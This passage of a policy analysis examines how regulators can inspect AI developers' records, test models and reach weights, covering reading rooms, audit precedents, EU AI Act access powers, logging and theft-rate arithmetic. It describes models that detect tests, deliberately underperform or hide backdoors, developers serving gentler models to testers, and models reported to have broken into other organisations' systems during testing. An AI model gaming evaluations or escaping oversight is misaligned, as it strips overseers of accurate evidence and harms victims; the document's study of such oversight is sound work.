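None of these source-code clauses expressly allows a regulator to send the code to a colleague abroad. The USMCA exception covers a specific investigation, and a developer could argue that a second country's investigation is a different one. Article 78 strengthens this argument by requiring any exchange with an authority outside the EU to comply with trade agreements. A British developer could cite Article 207 to oppose the transfer of its code from Brussels to Seoul.

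### Agreements between AI institutes

The government institutes that test AI models have much looser agreements than medicines or securities regulators. Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its mission statement describes shared aims but creates no legal duties. For their first joint test, members used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, so they did not need to exchange a developer's secrets.

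Britain and the United States signed a separate memorandum of understanding in April 2024. They planned to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release. They could do this without a binding agreement because the developers had consented.

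The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for US federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information unless the law authorises it. The FDA, which tells its staff to observe the Act when they deal with foreign counterparts, has a regulation that authorises sharing. A memorandum of understanding is not a law, so CAISI would normally need Anthropic's permission to give AISI a confidential file on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could have sent the file itself if it had wanted AISI to have it.

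The institutes can more easily share information that belongs to them. CAISI could teach AISI a new way of testing for hacking skills without revealing how any particular model performed. It might also be able to say it was worried about a model, as long as it left out the developer's secrets. AISI could then ask the developer better questions, but would still depend on the developer for answers.

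The United States and China have even less of a basis for sharing files. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such an announcement does not by itself require either government to hand over a developer's files or keep them secret. It also does not exempt American officials from the Trade Secrets Act.

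The channel could still be useful without any files. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, US officials could tell Beijing which systems to disconnect without explaining how the model worked. But even a short warning can reveal an unfixed weakness, and the recipients could exploit that weakness to attack other hospitals. The two governments would at least need to agree on who may read such warnings and to use them only for defence.

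## Reading under restrictions

In a view-only review, foreign officials read the material under supervision and never receive a copy, so promises about storage and destruction matter less. The officials can compare a developer's claims with its records, but they have no document to show if the developer later disputes a finding.

A developer cannot insist on a view-only review when the Commission demands documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, but it can offer one. The Commission has reasons to accept, because documents it does not hold cannot be stolen from it and are not covered by EU transparency law. Its officials' notes would still be open to requests. British transparency law also covers information that someone else holds on an authority's behalf, so a sealed copy that AISI left with a law firm might still be open to requests.

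### Inside the reading room

If Company A, the American developer in the earlier examples, let the AI Office read its virus tests this way, the two sides would first have to agree on which reviewers may read them. Company A could reasonably object to a reviewer who had just left a rival, but it should not have a veto, because it could then exclude the only virologist on the AI Office's team.

The files can stay at the developer's office, or the developer can bring them to the authority on a computer without a network connection and take it away afterwards. If the files stay, the reviewers must work on the developer's equipment, perhaps within earshot of its staff. Bringing the files to the authority gives the reviewers more privacy and saves them the flight to San Francisco, but the transcripts have to cross a border.

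Reviewers need to search the whole archive. If they can open only the files Company A selects, they may never learn that it left out a failed test. But a search for the name of one virus or one employee can show anyone watching where the investigation is heading. The authority should therefore keep the record of searches, and give the company a list of the opened files only after the review. Searches are hard to keep private on the company's own computers, which is a good argument for using a machine that both sides have checked.

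The rule on notes probably matters most. Reviewers who cannot take notes out of the room have to write their report from memory, which makes it easy for the developer to dispute. But if they may copy out whatever they like, the review is no longer view-only. A workable compromise would let them record the number and date of each document, the scores and their own conclusions, but not the laboratory instructions. Someone from the authority should check the notes before they leave the room, since a company employee might be tempted to remove criticism as well as laboratory instructions.

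A fixed end date limits the risk of a leak. But an incident may cast doubt on a test months after the reviewers leave, so they also need a right to return. A log should record who entered the room, when, and which files they opened. If a passage from the appendix appeared online, investigators would have a short list of people to question.

### American inspectors and Chinese audits

The best-documented precedent comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. China obstructed its inspections for more than a decade. In 2009 the Chinese securities regulator limited American access to audit documents, citing national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*.

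In 2020, Congress threatened to ban trading in companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not fully inspect for three years in a row. According to *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*, a fact sheet from the SEC, the American stock market regulator, this put roughly 200 Chinese companies at risk, with a combined market value of one to two trillion dollars. China signed an agreement on audit inspections in August 2022.

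The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on its agreement with the Chinese authorities lists three conditions. Inspectors could choose firms and audits without consulting those authorities. They could see complete working papers, the auditors' records of what they checked, and retain information as needed. They could also interview everyone who worked on an audit. The view-only process applied only to a limited set of "Restricted Data", including information that identifies individuals. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, noted at the time that the full agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check details such as the rules on notes.

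The first inspections took place in Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the board sent more than 30 staff over nine weeks to conduct inspections and investigations. It inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and deliberately picked types of audits that China had previously kept closed, such as those of large state-owned companies.

The inspectors expanded their review from five audits to eight. They added one at each firm after learning more about the work it did for other auditors, and another because a firm disclosed new information on the first day. They read thousands of pages on site. To test whether they could take documents away, they requested one batch halfway through and another at the end. The Chinese authorities met both deadlines.

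In May 2023 the PCAOB reported that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC audits, meaning they believed the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. The PCAOB expected about 40 per cent of all the audits it reviewed for 2022 to have deficiencies this serious. The inspectors had looked for risky cases, and inspectors usually find more deficiencies in a first inspection, so the comparison does not prove that Chinese audits were twice as bad. The findings do show that the inspectors saw enough to criticise the firms.

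The two governments described the access differently. The PCAOB wrote that China had not withheld or redacted anything. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (2022) said that the Americans had obtained the papers through Chinese regulators, that Chinese officials had taken part in the interviews, and that personal information had received special treatment under the agreement. Both accounts could be true if the inspectors saw the names in the viewing room and took away copies without them, but neither government gave this explanation. The officials' presence is a more serious concern, because an accountant may hesitate to criticise a state-owned company in front of them.

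In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million (Williams, 2023, *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*). This is only weak evidence that reading under restrictions can support a penalty, because PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong paid most of the money for employees sharing answers to internal training tests, which has little to do with the working papers.

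The arrangement was still in place in October 2026, when the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai, although Washington was examining the agreement more closely, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

The inspectors' freedom to choose what they review is probably the most useful part of this precedent for AI documentation. Three of the eight audits were not on their first list, and a developer's archive will likewise contain documents that a regulator did not initially know to request. The agreement also limited view-only treatment to the most sensitive data. The AI Office could similarly take copies of Company A's methods and scores, with supervised reading required only for the appendix. However, China accepted these terms under the threat of a trading ban, and AISI has no comparable leverage.

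### Redaction, staged release and data rooms

A developer can also black out sensitive passages and hand over the rest, but the reader then can't check what is missing. According to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, China and the PCAOB tried a pilot inspection in 2016, six years before their agreement, but the PCAOB could not complete it because the Chinese authorities had withheld and redacted some of the papers. The developer can partly address this problem by listing the reason for every redaction and letting one reviewer choose a few passages to read unredacted.

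Redaction works better for the published result. The public version of the KPMG report, the PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023), omits passages that American law keeps confidential. The PCAOB also withholds problems with a firm's quality control, and publishes them only if the firm does not fix them within a year. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI, in which the public would get a summary or redacted report, and the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full version. The one-year rule would give a developer time to repair a weak safeguard before attackers could read about it, but a year is far too long for AI because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

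In a staged release, the reviewers first get an index and the test methods, then the transcripts they select, and the most dangerous pages last, perhaps with only the virologist in the room. The reviewers will settle many questions before they need those pages. But a developer could use each stage to delay the next, so the agreement should set a deadline of a few days for every request.

A secure online data room lets reviewers read from their own offices. The software can block printing and downloading, mark each page with the reader's name, and cut off access on a set date, but it can't stop someone from photographing the screen. It also records how long each person spends on each page, so a developer that runs the room can see which passages worry the regulator. A data room suits test methods and design documents better than the virus appendix, where a single photograph could do lasting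 harm.

### Microsoft's viewing centres

Microsoft has shown governments its source code since 2003, when it set up its Government Security Program to reassure them that Windows had no hidden back doors. It later opened Transparency Centers in Redmond, Brussels, Singapore, Beijing and Brasília. Officials from agencies that have signed an agreement can read and search the code there, use analysis tools and question Microsoft's engineers. They may not change the code or take it away. They can also access some code online with a smart card.

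These centres show that a company can let rival governments examine the same secrets without giving any of them a copy. They show much less about what governments can find this way, because there is no public record of the visitors' findings comparable to the PCAOB's reports. Microsoft can cite the visits as a sign of openness even if the visitors learned nothing important.

The amount of code also limits what visitors can review. Windows is commonly estimated to have 50 million lines, which would fill a million pages at 50 lines a page. Five people each reading 80 pages a day would need 2,500 working days, or about ten years, to finish. Visitors therefore have to decide beforehand what to look for, such as how Windows creates encryption keys. Reviewers of an AI developer's source code would have to do the same, and could start with the software that blocks dangerous requests.

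Even a visitor who read every line would need to know that customers were running the same code.

### Huawei's code and the deployed product

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, which supplied equipment for Britain's telephone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had high-level British security clearance. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official, published an annual report on the centre's work. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

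The staff could read Huawei's source code, but telephone networks run binaries, the machine-readable files that a compiler produces from source code. To check that a binary came from the code they had read, the staff had to compile that code themselves and compare the result with Huawei's file. Huawei's build process made this very difficult because it relied on outdated tools, some of which could produce different files from the same code, so a mismatch did not prove tampering. In 2018 the oversight board reported that the centre could not confirm that the code it had examined was the code in use in British networks.

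The reading still produced useful findings. According to the board's 2019 report, one version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A flaw in an old version could remain in one copy after Huawei had fixed it in another. British officials attributed such defects to poor engineering, not to the Chinese state. The board concluded that it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

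In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions would have forced Huawei to redesign its products with different chips, and officials doubted that they could still manage the security risks. Their years of experience with the old products were of limited help with the redesigned ones.

AI products change quickly. A developer can keep a model's name while altering its weights, the instructions it receives before each conversation, or the filters that block dangerous answers. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those change.

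Company A's report should therefore identify the exact version of the model, instructions and filters used in each test. Reviewers can compare these with the company's release log, which shows what customers were using on a given day. If the company tested its model on 3 March and weakened a filter on 10 March, the good result from 3 March is weak evidence about the product on sale in April. The log is also a company document, so reviewers need to run some of the tests on the live product as well.

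### Five reviewers, ten days, 4,000 pages

The limits on time can matter as much as the limits on copying. If the AI Office sends five reviewers to read 4,000 pages of Company A's test records in ten days, each must read

4,000 ÷ (5 × 10) = 80 pages a day

Six hours of reading a day allows four and a half minutes a page if each page is read only once. If two people have to check every page, the load doubles to 160 pages a day. This schedule leaves no time for interviews or writing the report.

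Now assume that the 4,000 pages contain 800 transcripts of five pages each. In eight of them, the model gave dangerous help but Company A recorded a refusal. All eight are among the 80 transcripts about correcting mistakes in a laboratory procedure. The reviewers do not know any of this when they arrive.

They could draw 200 transcripts at random, which reduces the load to 20 pages a day. The sample misses all eight faulty transcripts only if every one of them is among the 600 that nobody reads. The chance of finding at least one is

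1 − (600/800 × 599/799 × … × 593/793) ≈ 0.90

On average, the sample would contain two of the eight. If the reviewers can then recall documents, they can ask for every transcript on the same subject. They will have read about 20 of the 80 already, so this adds some 60 transcripts, or 300 pages.

| Method | Pages read | Pages per reviewer per day | Chance of finding at least one fault | Chance of finding all eight |
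|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything once | 4,000 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 20 | 90% | Almost zero |
| Random sample, then recall | About 1,300 | 26 | 90% | 90% |
| Sample chosen by Company A | 1,000 | 20 | Unknown, possibly zero | Unknown, possibly zero |

The figures are based on reviewers recognising every fault they read, which is least likely at 80 pages a day. With sampling and recall, they read at the same pace for about two hours a day, which leaves time to reread difficult passages and question the people who scored the tests.

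Sampling is much worse at finding a single disastrous answer. If only one of the 800 transcripts contained such an answer, a sample of 200 would have a 25 per cent chance of including it. The reviewers would do better to read every transcript on the most dangerous subjects and sample the rest. They also need a complete list of transcripts to sample from, and should compare its length with the number of tests in the company's logs.

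Real archives can be much larger. Anthropic's search for breaches, for example, covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly, and the same method could help with archives too long to read. If the developer's own model writes the summaries, the reviewers should check a random selection of them against the originals.

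### Proving a finding without the page

After the review, Company A might dispute the reviewers' account of the eight transcripts. The simplest precaution is to have a company representative sign a record of each important finding on the day it is made. If the representative and the reviewers disagree about what is in a transcript, they can reread it while it is still on the screen.

The authority can also take away a hash of every file, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Nobody can reconstruct a long transcript from its hash. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, so if Company A later produces an altered transcript, the hashes will not match. But the hash cannot show that the transcript was genuine when the reviewers first saw it. To check that, they have to compare the transcript with other records, such as server logs,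 or ask the testers what happened.

The Commission can then demand the eight transcripts under Article 91. It would hold 40 pages instead of 4,000, and could use the hashes to confirm that they were the ones its reviewers had read. The PCAOB similarly read documents on site and then had the ones that supported its inspections transferred. AISI would need an agreement that lets it demand documents after a visit and requires the developer to preserve them. Otherwise the developer could delete a transcript, leaving AISI with only its hash.

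## Testing a model under foreign supervision

Officials who run a model themselves can learn things that its documentation does not contain. Company A's records may show that its model refused every request to correct a laboratory procedure for growing a virus, but not whether the model could have made the corrections, or how it would have answered a question that nobody at the company thought of. By running the model, the AI Office can ask its own questions, vary the wording and language, and check whether the product on sale behaves like the version described in the report.

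### What each level of access reveals

Officials can test a model through its public interface without permission, but they see only what the developer already sells. This is enough to show whether the finished product gives dangerous help, but it measures the model's abilities poorly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters hide a model's real abilities, and that limits on customers' requests may leave testers with too few answers for a reliable result. The test also comes too late to affect the launch, because the model is already on sale.

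An interface without safeguards lets testers switch off the filters or use a "helpful-only" version. They can then measure what information the model can provide and, by switching the filters back on, how much protection the filters add. If they can also read the model's written reasoning, they can often tell a refusal from a real inability to answer. This is still black-box access because the testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but a dishonest tester, or a thief with a tester's password, could use the model to help plan a real attack.

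Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it knows. Testers who see only the answers have to estimate these probabilities by asking repeatedly. If the model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts is

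1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

If the model gives a particular answer with a probability of 0.001, testers who see only its answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that one at least once. If they can also see the token probabilities, they can calculate the answer's probability directly by multiplying those of its tokens, for instance 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 for an answer of three tokens. This works best for short answers, such as the name of a chemical, because the model could phrase a long instruction in many different ways.

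A tester can also use the same numbers to learn about the model's design. In its last step, a model typically multiplies a list of perhaps 10,000 internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. At most 10,000 sets of these scores can be mathematically independent, no matter how many the tester collects. The tester can therefore count the independent sets to find the length of the internal list, which is a clue to the model's size. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Nicholas Carlini and others extracted such details from commercial models.

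White-box access lets testers see all of a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and its gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its answer. Testers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in the activations that accompany lying or deliberate underperformance. Probes are useful because some models detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Testers can use the gradients to search for a weak point instead of guessing. A thief could use the gradients to reconstruct parts of the model, but the developer can reduce that risk by running the tests on its own servers.

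Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples, shows how dangerous the model could become if a customer or thief did the same. It therefore gives a more reliable upper limit on the danger than questioning the model alone. The testers don't need a copy of the weights, because they can send their examples to the developer's servers. But the testing produces a more dangerous model that someone has to delete, and a set of training examples that would help an attacker remove the safeguards from a stolen copy.

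Employee-level access covers the company as well as the model. In October 2026, Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had opened its internal systems to METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of the model's architecture. METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

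Testers embedded in a company can examine models that it uses only internally, and can ask staff what went wrong. Apollo Research's main argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) is that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself, but the timing of the problem supports its argument.

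Employee-level access also exposes the most secrets, including source code and plans for future models. Whether a tester could copy the weights depends on how well the company protects them from its own staff. The term can cover different amounts of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

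### How much access is enough?

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of a test: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Grey-box, with token probabilities and fine-tuning | White-box, with activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
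| Information | For example, the model's standing instructions and the company's statements about its own tests | Also how the company ran its tests, and the settings and tools the model uses | Also full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A launch that depends on the test result |

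They believe Level 1 is the minimum that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must provide to outside evaluators, though they admit the Code is open to interpretation. They think companies can achieve Level 2. Level 3 was still experimental in January 2026, when apparently no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a commercial model with secret weights.

Generous access in one respect can partly make up for limited access in another. Testers who can see token probabilities, for example, need fewer answers to reach a reliable result, which helps if they have only a week. But even complete documentation will not reliably reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. White-box methods are more likely to find one.

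The paper recommends limiting leaks by keeping the weights behind an interface, giving testers temporary accounts with access only to what they need, and dividing sensitive tasks among several people. It also recommends logs of who connected and what they did, non-disclosure agreements, and supervised rooms for the most sensitive documents. It suggests that these measures, many of them common in other industries, can probably keep the risks under control. This is plausible for a private testing firm that wants more work from the developer, but less certain for a foreign authority, which the developer can't easily sue and which may have the legal power to refuse some of the restrictions.

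Brundage and colleagues consider how far others can rely on the result. Their four AI Assurance Levels apply to a company's practices as well as its models. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical access | Length and cost | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Black-box testing, some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
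| 2: moderate | Grey-box testing, log samples, decision records, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

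At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests. They also compare statistical patterns in the answers to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily.

The AI Office might get white-box access to Company A's best-known model and still know nothing about a more dangerous one that only the company's researchers use. Its findings about the first model could be very reliable even if it learned little from them about the company.

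### The EU's power to demand access

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out two grounds on which the AI Act allows the AI Office to test a general-purpose model. If the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, the office can test the model to check whether the developer complies with the Act. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. This second ground applies only to models with systemic risk, but the office does not have to request documents first.

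In either case, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. Officials from 27 governments may therefore hear of a planned test before the developer does. The office can also choose to hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This could save time, for instance by establishing which versions of the model exist, but it would also give the developer time to prepare.

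The Commission must state its purpose, as it must when requesting documents, so Company A would learn the subject of the test but not the questions.

Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 sets out what the Commission can demand. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means of access, the parts of the model covered and the conditions. It can also set a minimum speed so that a developer cannot hinder the test with a slow connection. Access may include source code, weights and the computers that run the model, and testers may inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may get the same access as the developer's employees, or more. The developer must also remove technical and other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

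Much of this was already in the March draft, which covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). A developer could challenge the list in court, because Article 92 mentions interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools" and source code, but not weights. The Commission would presumably reply that the general wording covers weights.

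A developer can argue more strongly from the rule that access must be appropriate to the purpose of the test. To check whether Company A's filters stop questions about viruses, the AI Office needs the finished product and perhaps a version without filters, but not the training code. The AI Office could more easily justify asking for activations if it wanted to find out whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests.

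If the Commission finds initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious harm through testing, it can take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings.

### Who keeps the logs?

Article 2(3) lets the Commission order a developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

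Testers want this mainly to protect their questions. In a made-up example, the AI Office has 400 questions about viruses and uses 200 in a first test. The model gives dangerous help on 60 of them. Company A reads the questions in its logs and trains the model to refuse them. When the office repeats the test, the model helps on only four. If the office then asks the other 200 questions and the model helps on 56, the model has learned to refuse questions from the first set without becoming much safer.

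An authority should keep some test questions in reserve to replace any that the developer may have seen. It also needs the reserve because an accused developer has a right to see the evidence against it. The Commission does not generally have to disclose its internal documents, but it may have to reveal some questions to prove its case.

Company A would also learn from the logs what investigators suspect. If investigators spend three days testing one filter, the company knows where to look for a fault, or what to explain away. A developer could also recognise the testers' account and give it a more cautious version of the model, much as Volkswagen's software cut its cars' emissions when it detected a test. Switching off the logs would not prevent this, so the testers should also ask some of their questions through an ordinary customer account.

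The developer has equally good reasons to keep the logs. A sudden rise in requests may be the only sign that someone has stolen a tester's password or is collecting answers to train a rival model. If the AI Office reports that the model gave dangerous help in 30 conversations, Company A will want to read them before it accepts the finding.

The incidents of 2026 are another reason to log tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack. If a model escaped during an AI Office test that nobody had logged, the victims might never find out how it got in.

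The regulation does not specify who should keep a record if the developer is not allowed to. One solution would be to divide the log. The developer would keep the security data, such as which account connected, when, how much data left the system, and whether anyone tried to reach the weights. An independent custodian would hold the questions and answers in encrypted form and open them only in cases agreed beforehand, such as a security alarm, an escape or a disputed finding. Each entry could contain a hash of the one before it, so that altering or deleting an entry would break the chain and reveal the change. The tamper-evident logs that Brundage and colleagues want at their highest level serve a similar purpose, although their main concern is deception by the company.

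Divided custody has weaknesses too. The timing and length of requests can reveal something about the test, and the custodian's archive would attract thieves. If the custodian takes two days to open a file, it will be of little help during an attack, so an automatic monitor should be able to stop a suspicious session without showing its contents to anyone. Since Company A owns the computers, the Commission would still have to check that the company was not secretly keeping a second log.

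Technical tools may allow a developer to keep its model secret from a tester, and the tester to keep its questions secret from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried software from the non-profit OpenMined that runs a test inside a protected part of a chip. But Brundage and colleagues note that the trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the test on its behalf. Under Article 4 of the regulation, it can choose them through a public call for applicants and keep a list of people it can appoint later without a new call. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through the EU's normal procurement procedures.

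To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

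These are factors for the Commission to weigh, not automatic bars, so it can appoint people with useful experience. METR and Apollo Research learned to test models inside AI companies by working with those companies. If every contract with an AI company disqualified a tester, the Commission could not appoint many of the people best able to do the work.

The Commission would have good reason not to appoint Accenture to test Anthropic's models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should examine a lab with which they have other significant business. A rival developer might also object to Accenture seeing its secrets.

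Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or can use, suitable security procedures. The expert must maintain these procedures during the appointment and comply with the secrecy rules in Article 78 of the AI Act and Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The regulation does not set a technical standard, so the Commission has to decide whether a university laboratory's computers are secure enough for Company A's test results.

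Company A can submit reasoned objections if it thinks an expert lacks the required competence or independence, but it has no veto. The regulation does not expressly entitle it to learn the expert's name before the work begins. The objection procedure also does not expressly cover poor security, so a developer that discovered an expert was keeping transcripts on an unprotected laptop would have to persuade the Commission to act on its own initiative.

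The Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence has come into serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information. It may also do so if a developer's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This is hard to prove for a company that may know little about the expert's finances. The provision refers to the wrong paragraph of the regulation, although a court would probably treat this as a drafting error. A dismissed expert will still know what they have learned, so Company A should raise its concerns before the test starts.

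The AI Office is separately developing a system to score the qualifications and independence of evaluators that developers hire to meet their duties under Article 55. Experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission could eventually use the scores to choose its own experts, but it has not announced plans to do so.

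### Has the Commission used the power?

By December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model under Article 92. ENISA's tests of Mythos and GPT-6 Astra relied on access that the developers granted voluntarily. Hardwareluxx reported in October that the Commission was only requesting information. In November, Virkkunen told ECO that information requests always came first, but that investigations were also possible. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish a demand for access, so it could have made one without the public knowing.

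The AI Office was still deciding how the most intrusive tests should work. On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access over a long period. It asked what such evaluators should see, how long they should stay, what they could publish, and how to settle disputes over the scope of their work.

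The further questions that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic in November could lead to a first compliance test under Article 92. The condition for one would be met if the answers leave important gaps. But whether the Act covers escapes during testing is disputed, so a developer facing a demand for access to an unreleased model would have a reason to go to court before complying.

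## Model weights: inspection without a copy

Promises of secrecy work better for documents than for weights. If a report on Company A's safeguards leaked, the company could change the filters described in the report, but it could not disable a stolen model, which a thief could run the same day. Even if an official warned Company A within an hour of the theft, it would be too late, and a court could enforce an order to delete the copy only against people it could find.

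### Three meanings of "access to weights"

The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 lets the Commission ask for "access to model weights" when it evaluates a model, but does not specify whether the Commission may take a copy. The phrase could describe three different arrangements.

If Company A transfers a copy of the weights to computers that the AI Office controls, testers can run any test they like without the company learning their questions. They can also repeat a test years later, even if the company has withdrawn the model. However, the company then depends entirely on the office's security to protect that copy.

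During an on-site inspection, the weights stay on the developer's machines and officials work there. The officials can still read activations or fine-tune the model, but they must rely on equipment owned by the company they are investigating. Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier labs, which Martino Lena mentions, would suit this kind of access.

Blind computation gives the examiner the result of a calculation on the weights without revealing the weights. Either the calculation runs in a protected area that neither side can look into, or the developer runs it and supplies a mathematical proof that it did so correctly.

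Company A could argue that the regulation rarely justifies a copy of the weights, because access must be appropriate to the purpose of the test and most tests work just as well on site. The regulation also compares the access requested with that of the developer's own employees, and in a well-run company few employees can copy the weights. But the Commission may ask for more access than employees have. It would have a good case for a copy if it had caught a developer swapping models during an on-site test. Sending the copy to Brussels might still require an American export licence.

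### How long a theft takes

Weights have one advantage over documents, which is their size. Suppose Company A's model has one trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes. If a thief can send data out at 1 gigabit a second, the theft takes an afternoon:

1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits

16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits a second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

Now suppose the company lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold the weights:

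2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 200 days

Security staff then have more than six months to notice the theft. The same cap does not protect documents, because a thief could take more than 3,000 risk reports of 3 megabytes each in a day without reaching it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way.

The 200 days are an upper estimate. A thief could first compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which makes the model slightly worse and cuts the time to 50 days. The cap also has to cover every way out, including drives carried out in people's pockets, since a 2-terabyte drive is smaller than a phone.

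Ordinary testing fits easily under the cap. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes, so testers could collect 2.5 million answers a day. Activations take up much more space. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations for one token take up 2 megabytes, and the testers would reach the cap after 5,000 tokens, or fewer than ten pages of text. They should therefore analyse activations on the machines that hold the weights and take away only the results.

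### Working on the developer's machines

An on-site test needs stricter rules than a reading room. Company A would set up a computer that can reach the model but not the internet. The officials would bring their questions on an encrypted drive and leave it behind for destruction, because guards cannot easily tell whether an outgoing drive contains test scores or part of the model. The officials could take the results out on paper or send them over a connection so slow that transferring the weights would take years.

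Company A has to trust the officials not to smuggle anything out, but it can search their bags and film the room. The officials have a harder problem, because their questions must reach the model in readable form and they cannot tell whether the computer is secretly recording those questions or whether the company has loaded a less dangerous model for the inspection. They can bring their own computer to store the questions and score the answers, which at least hides the scoring method and any questions they haven't yet asked.

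Despite this weakness, on-site inspection is probably the best choice today for deep tests of the largest models. It works with any kind of test, including probes, fine-tuning and simulated hacking, and needs no new technology.

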